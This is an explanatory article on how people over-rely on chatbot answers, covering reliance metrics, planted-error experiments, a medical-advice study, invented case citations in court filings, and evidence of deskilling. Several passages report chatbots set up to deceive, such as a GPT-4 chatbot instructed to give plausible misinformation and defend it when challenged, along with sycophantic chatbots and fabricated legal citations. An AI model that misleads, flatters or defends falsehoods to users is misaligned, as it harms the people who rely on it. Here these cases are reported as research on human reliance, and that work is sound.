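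In the puzzle, the chatbot could mislead people just by offering examples that fitted what they already believed, without saying anything false. A user who checks each statement separately may therefore find nothing wrong and still end up too confident in the conclusion.

### Human-like manner

Friendliness might also make people less inclined to check, but the evidence is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that gave the same replies, except that one began half of them with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Ratings of the friendlier agent's warmth rose by 33% on average and ratings of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%.

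Participants who thought the friendlier agent was more competent also relied on it more, and reliance differed by up to 30% between groups with different opinions of its competence. This doesn't show that seeming competent causes reliance, because the researchers grouped participants by their opinions afterwards. Some may have rated the agent highly because they had already decided to rely on it.

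Cheng and colleagues gave some participants advice in a warm, informal style and others the same advice in a machine-like style. Whether the chatbot agreed with participants mattered, but its style made no significant difference to whether they thought they were in the right and, on its own, had no clear effect on trust.

Yazan and colleagues did find that people agreed with a warm chatbot more often than with a neutral one when it was wrong. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from one of the two chatbots, and were free to look things up. The chatbot gave each participant three correct and three incorrect answers. For instance, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it might name the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Yazan and colleagues think the warm style probably made participants less certain of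 their own judgement. But whether participants checked the answers depended more on how much they trusted chatbots beforehand than on the chatbot's warmth.

These experiments measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict one another. Together they suggest that a chatbot's friendly manner has at most a small effect on how often people rely on it, though it may lead them to accept a wrong answer when they are unsure.

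### Errors that nobody discovers

Nora may not correct a mistaken estimate of *p* as she gains experience because, like the users who asked about rare drug combinations, she counts every error she doesn't discover as a success.

Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and Nora discovers a fifth of its errors. She discovers one of the five errors in her first 50 answers, and 20 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Both times she concludes that the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time. This mistaken belief led her to skip a worthwhile check in the earlier example.

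More experience makes this worse because she becomes surer of the wrong error rate. After 50 answers, the usual margin of error around her 2% estimate is about four points, so she might still allow for an error rate of 6%, high enough to make checking worthwhile. After 1,000 answers, the margin is less than one point, and she would rule out anything above 3%.

Whether Nora checks answers also affects what she learns about the chatbot. A friend who uses the same chatbot checks every answer and catches 80% of the errors. He concludes that it is wrong 8% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold, so he keeps checking. Nora discovers only the errors that become apparent without checking, so she doesn't start. Both apply the rule correctly to what they have seen, and neither is likely to see anything that changes their mind. Nora could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of answers,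 including ones she has no reason to doubt. In 50 answers, she would find about four of the five errors.

Some evidence from real conversations suggests that inexperienced users miss most failures. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the output is wrong, off-target or inadequate but the user doesn't catch or react to it, and so leaves with "a false sense of success". *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users, compared with 22.1% among the highly skilled. The highly skilled users had more failures overall, apparently because they pushed back more and so exposed more of them.

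The fifth in Nora's example is therefore not especially pessimistic for a beginner. But the real figures may exaggerate the problem. An AI model labelled the failures from the text of the conversations, so if a user noticed a mistake and closed the window without saying so, the model would probably have labelled the failure invisible.

Some users notice that they got poor results but don't blame the chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most couldn't tell the two apart. One participant who felt they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot thought this was because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Someone who explains failures this way learns to change their questions but not to raise their estimate of *p*.

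### Decision or habit

We can't tell whether people decided a check wasn't worth the trouble or never thought of checking by looking at a single question, or at how often they check overall. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on a source in an AI-generated summary in only 1% of visits. That may be a bad habit, but many searches are about things that hardly matter, and for those the rule is not to click.

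Better evidence would come from changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the same person's behaviour changes. Someone who decides whether to check each answer should check more when the stakes rise, when checking takes less effort or when she learns that the chatbot is often wrong about the subject, while someone acting out of habit will do much the same in every case. Jaidka and Cai report that people are more likely to seek a second opinion on medical and legal answers than on grammar or trivia, so at least some users respond to the stakes.

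Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages their participants visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, and their earlier trust in chatbots mattered more than the features of a particular answer. This pattern looks like habit, but never checking was a reasonable choice for participants who didn't care about being right for its own sake, because they received only 10p per question. Even if a wrong answer had cost them the full 10p, and they had known that half the answers were wrong, a check that caught 80% of errors would have been worth only 4p to them.

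Yazan and colleagues also describe the participants who always checked as under-relying on the chatbot, because these participants wrongly thought the questions were too hard for it. Half the answers were wrong, so the participants' caution seems fair. Checking a correct answer before accepting it may waste time, but it doesn't mean rejecting correct output.

A habit of not checking can be reasonable too, because deciding whether to check takes effort. If Nora has never found a mistake in the chatbot's punctuation, and mistakes there would be easy to see, she may as well stop thinking about it. The danger is that she will also accept its answers about medicines out of habit, because she types those questions into the same box.

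To find out why a user doesn't check a chatbot's answers about medicines, a researcher could ask her how often she thinks they are wrong, then tell her the true rate. If she starts checking, a mistaken belief about the error rate explains why she didn't check before. If she still doesn't check, even though she accepts the new figure, knows that an error could put her in hospital and can easily ring a pharmacist, habit is the more likely explanation.

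## How excessive reliance is measured and what experiments have found

Researchers must know when advice is wrong to measure excessive reliance, so they often plant the errors themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted a chatbot followed about four in five of its planted wrong answers. People can also rely too little. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which participants often left out a relevant medical condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

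### Answering before and after the advice

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's advice and answers again. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can record whether her first answer, the advice and her final answer were right. They learn most about her reliance when her first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree and she keeps her answer, they can't tell whether she relied on the advice.

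Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the advice is right, and a low value indicates under-reliance. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong, and a low value indicates over-reliance. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would score 1 on both.

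Suppose Nora takes a test about medicines and disagrees with the chatbot on 40 questions. The chatbot is right on 30 of them and Nora is right on the other 10. She corrects 24 of her 30 errors, so her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. She keeps 4 of her 10 right answers, so her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. She usually follows correct advice, but she also usually gives up a right answer when the chatbot contradicts it.

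A single agreement rate would hide this. Nora followed the chatbot on 30 of the 40 questions, 24 times to her benefit and 6 times to her cost, which is 75%. Two other people with the same rate could do much better or much worse:

| | Own errors corrected | Own right answers kept | Advice followed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 24 of 30 (0.8) | 4 of 10 (0.4) | 30 of 40 | 28 |
| Sam | 30 of 30 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 30 of 40 | 40 |
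| Tom | 20 of 30 (0.67) | 0 of 10 (0) | 30 of 40 | 20 |

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested different ways of explaining an AI system's advice. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the advice, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants apparently followed more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

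Researchers don't agree on names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists one scheme in which correcting an error after receiving correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" and another in which it counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing studies therefore need to check what the researchers counted.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a common definition in which reliance is appropriate when people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. Researchers can report the share of all decisions that were appropriate, but this share can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised it by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference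 that could be due to chance. They had become more willing to follow advice in general, which raises the share of appropriate decisions if most of the advice is right.

### Separating too much reliance from poor choices

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in how researchers interpret these experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the AI's advice more. But when researchers look into why people do worse than the AI, they mostly find them accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

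Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's side. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. This decision-maker knows how likely each side is to be right, but not which side is right.

Suppose 25 of Nora's 40 disagreements are about common drugs and 15 are about rare ones. The chatbot is right in 24 of the 25 common cases but only 6 of the 15 rare ones. Someone who knew these rates would follow the chatbot on common drugs and keep her own answers on rare ones, and would get 24 + 9 = 33 right. That means following the chatbot in 25 of 40 cases, or 62.5%. Nora follows it in 75%, so she over-relies.

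We can estimate how many correct answers she loses this way by comparing her with someone who also follows the chatbot 30 times but chooses the best occasions. This second person follows it in all 25 common cases and in 5 of the rare ones. On average, she gets 24 of the common cases right, 2 of the 5 rare cases where she follows the chatbot, and 6 of the other 10.

| Way of deciding | Right out of 40 |
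|---|---|
| Best use of the information | 33 |
| Best use while following the chatbot 30 times | 32 |
| Always following the chatbot | 30 |
| Nora's actual choices | 28 |

Following the chatbot too often costs Nora only one answer. She loses four more because she follows it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*, and divide each by the most that combining both sources could add to the better of the two alone, which is 33 − 30 = 3:

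reliance loss = (33 − 32) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33

discrimination loss = (32 − 28) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33

The distinction resembles Lee and See's between calibration and resolution, and it affects what would help Nora. She would gain more from knowing that the chatbot is unreliable about rare drugs than from trusting it less on every topic, which would help her little.

When Guo and colleagues applied this method to published experiments, it changed the interpretation of some results. In a study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In every condition, they did worse than they would have by always following the AI. The AI was so much better at the task that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using the participants' own judgement. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

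Bansal and colleagues used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations didn't help because participants relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Their main calculation may exaggerate that loss because it gives the ideal decision-maker some hindsight, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation.

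### Planted errors in chatbot answers

Chatbot users often have no first answer to compare with the advice. Nora asked whether ibuprofen was safe with sertraline because she had no view of her own. A researcher could ask her to guess first, but the guess might mean little, and guessing might also make her examine the chatbot's answer more critically than she would at home. Reliance is also hard to measure in a conversation, because a user may ask several follow-up questions and then mix the chatbot's sentences with her own.

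Researchers can instead have the chatbot give wrong answers and count how many end up in people's work. They can also compare these people with a group that has no chatbot. Because participants don't record their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, researchers can use the comparison to estimate how many would have been right without it, but not which ones.

Shaw and Nave gave participants seven questions on which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

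In the first of three experiments, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it after consulting | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, consulted or not | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence didn't clearly fall when they happened to get more wrong advice.

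The 79.8% figure overstates the harm from wrong advice, because people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong anyway, often presumably by giving the same tempting answer. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, participants followed its advice about 42% of the time, but their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without it. So perhaps a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right one, assuming that the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants averaged about 51% correct, slightly more than the 46% of people working alone.

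Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of cases as surrender. In 19.7%, participants overrode the chatbot and answered correctly, and in the rest they overrode it but still answered incorrectly. Shaw and Nave measured whether people followed the advice, not how much they scrutinised it, so a participant who read the justification carefully, tried the sum and made the same mistake would count as having surrendered.

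### Recording how people use the answers

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Chang Liu and colleagues tried to observe users' failure to scrutinize a chatbot's answers. They recruited 77 people, with an average age of 22, from two universities. They instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to give plausible misinformation and defend it if challenged.

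Each participant did three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 errors, such as stating that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. Finally, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices. For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work.

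A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses longer than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group similar stretches. It produced 154 groups. They kept 54 whose over-reliance scores were similar in data they had held back for testing, and 18 of these had clearly high or low scores. They published the dataset and described five patterns:

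| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Starting the task | No sustained reading at the start | Read the task carefully first |
| Returning to the chatbot | For each item they ranked | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
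| Editing | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and moved long blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it complicates the idea of surrender because they noticed that something might be wrong. One user pointed out to the chatbot that there is no air on the moon. Another wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". They had checked the answer by asking the same chatbot, which had instructions to defend its errors, so the check had almost no chance of catching a mistake.

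The patterns are correlations, and the evidence for them is weaker than the number of recorded stretches suggests, because each participant supplied many overlapping stretches and each stretch received the score for the entire task. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and gave them little time, so frequent pasting may have been a sensible way to finish. The score for the ranking task is relative, running from the participant who gained most or lost least with the chatbot to the one who lost most, so a middling score doesn't show whether the chatbot did any harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

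### Comparing trust scores with behaviour

These experiments can test whether people who score high on a trust questionnaire rely more on AI. Shaw and Nave gave participants three items from the Jian scale. In their first experiment, participants whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had 3.47 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is equivalent to, for example, following wrong answers about 93% of the time rather than 80%. Across all three experiments, people with higher trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Their trust scores therefore predicted how much they relied on the chatbot, but not how well they judged when to rely on it.

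Participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, so following the chatbot may have affected the trust they reported. The association between trust and following may also be weaker in other settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between people's subjective reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so subjective reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more.

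How strongly a user agrees with a statement such as "I can always rely on" a chatbot is some evidence of how they will act, but two people who give the same answer may act very differently.

### Leaving out correct medical suggestions

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might occur at home, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action and drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

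When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

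Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

But the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Since fewer than 34.5% of the final answers contained one, participants must have under-relied on the models, leaving out every relevant condition in nearly half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned one.

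The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating correct conditions from incorrect ones. Copying every suggestion would have given them more relevant conditions but also many irrelevant ones, so it is too simple to say that they should have trusted the chatbots more.

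People with medical training also under-rely on AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one and worse than the model alone. Such results could come from ignoring good advice, accepting bad advice or both, which is why Guo and colleagues' separation is useful.

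Tests without real users did not reveal these problems. The models often scored over 60%, roughly the pass mark, on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it had a success rate below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

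### Error rates, stakes and older models

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. By comparison, OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of everyday responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking with web access. Planting many errors lets researchers study more of them, but it also gives participants more chances to become suspicious. People might therefore accept an even larger share of the errors from a chatbot that is nearly always right.

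People who use a more accurate chatbot can accept a larger share of its errors and still act on far fewer errors overall. If users follow 80% of the wrong answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, they act on 40 wrong answers for every 100 answers it gives. If they follow 95% of the wrong answers from one that is wrong 5% of the time, they act on fewer than 5. Judging how dangerous a chatbot is therefore requires its error rate as well as the share of errors that people accept.

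Experiments with low stakes may exaggerate over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. Participants in the other experiments therefore probably followed some wrong answers because they made too little effort or had too little information. The same participants received both money and feedback, so the separate effects are unknown. Participants with both still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

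Real decisions can also be urgent, which may make people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer. When participants had only 30 seconds per question, they overrode a wrong chatbot and answered correctly in 6.2% of the cases where they consulted one. Bean and colleagues paid participants a flat £2.25 to imagine symptoms, so the participants had neither the fear of a real illness nor a strong reason to answer correctly.

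The age of the models matters more in some experiments than in others. Shaw and Nave set the error rate themselves, so a newer model with the same hidden instructions would have given the same wrong answers, though perhaps with better justifications. In the medical experiment, the models made their own mistakes, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably do better when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would too. A model that asked about missing symptoms might well help users more than one that simply knew more medicine.

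### Invented cases in court filings

Some lawyers representing real clients have cited court cases that a chatbot invented, which is evidence of excessive reliance outside the laboratory. *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI system made up, usually citations. In an early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, a New York lawyer had used ChatGPT and cited invented cases. The judge fined the lawyers involved and their firm $5,000.

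Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had expected the publicity around that story to deter other lawyers. In May 2025, he found 116 cases from 12 countries in the database, 20 of them from that month. By the end of December there were about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

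Both lawyers and people representing themselves have filed citations invented by chatbots. A lawyer can usually look up a case in a legal database within minutes and would find that an invented one doesn't exist. That check is almost always worth the time, since a missed error can bring a fine or damage a client's case. A person without a lawyer may not know where to look, or that chatbots invent cases at all.

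Specialist legal research tools retrieve real documents, which may lead some lawyers to rely on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Courts have responded with warnings, fines and referrals to disciplinary bodies. Some have also changed their procedures. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Judges have complained that invented citations distract from the merits of cases.

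The count can't show how often lawyers over-rely on chatbots, because it includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material, a court wrote about it and Charlotin learned of the decision. An analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society of American lawyers in the database left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations in his brief, because the court hadn't yet issued a written opinion. The growth in the count may reflect more careless filings, but also wider use of chatbots, more suspicious judges and more people sending Charlotin cases.

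Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings that people prepared with a chatbot, including those they checked properly, and nobody has that number. The 1,492 known cases would be about 1.5% of the total if there were 100,000 such filings in the United States, but about 0.015% if there were ten million. Counting the invented citations that nobody noticed would raise either percentage.

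## What happens to users who depend on chatbots over time

A lawyer can check a case that a chatbot cited because she once learned legal research. If she left her research to chatbots for several years, she might lose some of that skill, and a lawyer who used chatbots from the start of her career might never acquire it. Both would find it harder to check a chatbot's work, which could lead them to rely on it more. There is good evidence that people learn less when a chatbot gives them the answers. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker, and the idea that weaker skills make people rely on chatbots more is still mostly conjecture.

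### How reliance could become complete dependence

Someone who regularly asks a chatbot for answers gets less practice at working them out herself, so she may become worse at it. As her knowledge of the subject declines, she also notices fewer of the chatbot's mistakes. She then relies on it more and practises even less.

This can happen even to someone who sensibly checks an answer whenever a check prevents an average loss greater than the effort it takes. Suppose Maya, a trainee pharmacist, uses a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and each missed error causes her a loss of 50, measured in the same units as effort. At first she catches 80% of errors, so a check prevents an average loss of 4 and is worth the 2 units of effort it takes. After a year of little practice, she catches only 40% and takes longer, so a check prevents an average loss of 2 but takes 3 units of effort. It now makes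 sense for her to stop checking, although the chatbot is no more accurate than before. Checking was also a form of practice, so her skills may decline further.

Maya isn't completely dependent while she can still ask a colleague or open a reference book, but people may stop using those sources. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, though they still asked about business rules and project conventions.

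Nora, by contrast, never knew enough pharmacology to judge the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, so she can't lose that skill. But if its answers keep seeming right, she may get out of the habit of ringing a pharmacist.

### Less practice

Some students seem to practise less now that chatbots can answer their homework. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study in which students spent less and less time on maths word problems from early 2023, but about as long as before on graphing problems. By late 2025, the average time per word problem had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, from about four minutes to less than three. It fell by 9% among middle school students and hardly at all among fifth graders. The researchers believe that some students were spending only seconds on each problem because AI was answering it.

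In a more direct test, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated assistant for help more often when help was easier to get. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. This could partly be because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

### Learning less with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when students lose a chatbot they have practised with. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised maths with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had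 GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer.

According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who practised with GPT Base, the unrestricted version, solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students who practised with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

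Because this was a randomised trial, it is strong evidence that GPT Base caused the lower test scores. But the students were learning new material, so they hadn't lost a skill they once had. The GPT Tutor result shows that using a chatbot doesn't always harm learning, though that group's much better practice scores didn't carry over to the test either.

Longer-term data are consistent with this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers also estimated lower scores on later entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between users and non-users could explain some of the fall.

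Adults with professional experience can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

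The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. They weren't clearly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without AI did not. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant:

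| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
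| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations causes better learning. Curious programmers might have asked more questions, and might have learned more even without AI. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer tools, which can write code with less input from the user.

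In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) analysed 585 people who worked through 11 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 available with the answers already loaded. On three further problems without AI, those who had used the version with the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for the control group. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so it caused this small difference.

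Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, although they had received no more help than that group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on an easy pretest hadn't clearly differed. So the 65% may be partly explained by what kind of person asks for answers. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once they lost the assistant.

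### Whether experts lose skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination and is not a chatbot. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

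In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

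However, the study had no comparison group of doctors whose centres had not introduced AI, so anything else that changed over those six months could have lowered the rate, such as the season or the mix of patients. For instance, if doctors used AI mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

Critics raised several of these problems in the journal that published the study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because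 advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could miss a real fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish study's ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a lasting loss that large seems unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different growths.

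The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss would still matter in a clinic that used AI every day, because if the AI broke down, the doctors would have to work without it before their skills had recovered.

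The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The improvement after AI wasn't clear once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. The doctors also gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

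Some studies are more encouraging about training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of only six doctors and report, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at it kept improving. Three years of ordinary practice could partly explain these results.

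### Weaker checking and more reliance

People who know less about a subject probably catch fewer errors in it, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the effect on learning. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which are the skills a programmer needs to check an assistant's code. But they hadn't planned that comparison, and the quiz used prepared questions instead of asking people to check an assistant's real output.

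*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims over several weeks. They did better with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help didn't clearly improve from one session to the next. Over the weeks, they became less accurate on new claims they judged just after using AI. The study had no group that never used AI, so Rani and colleagues can't tell whether AI caused the decline or people got tired of the task.

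There is even less evidence that weaker skills lead to more reliance. Shen and Tamkin mention a semester-long study by Poitras and colleagues in which students who were less proficient at coding were more likely to ask AI for help. This fits the loop, but beginners may simply need more help. Four of Shen and Tamkin's own participants went from asking questions to having the assistant write everything within 35 minutes, too soon for their skills to have declined much.

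Researchers could test this step by randomly assigning people to work with or without a chatbot for several months, then giving everyone the same chatbot with some errors planted in its answers. If the loop is real, people who had used the chatbot from the start should check its answers less and accept more of the errors. Shen and Tamkin ended their study after the unaided test, as did Liu and colleagues, so neither study shows whether people who had learned less would have relied on AI more afterwards.

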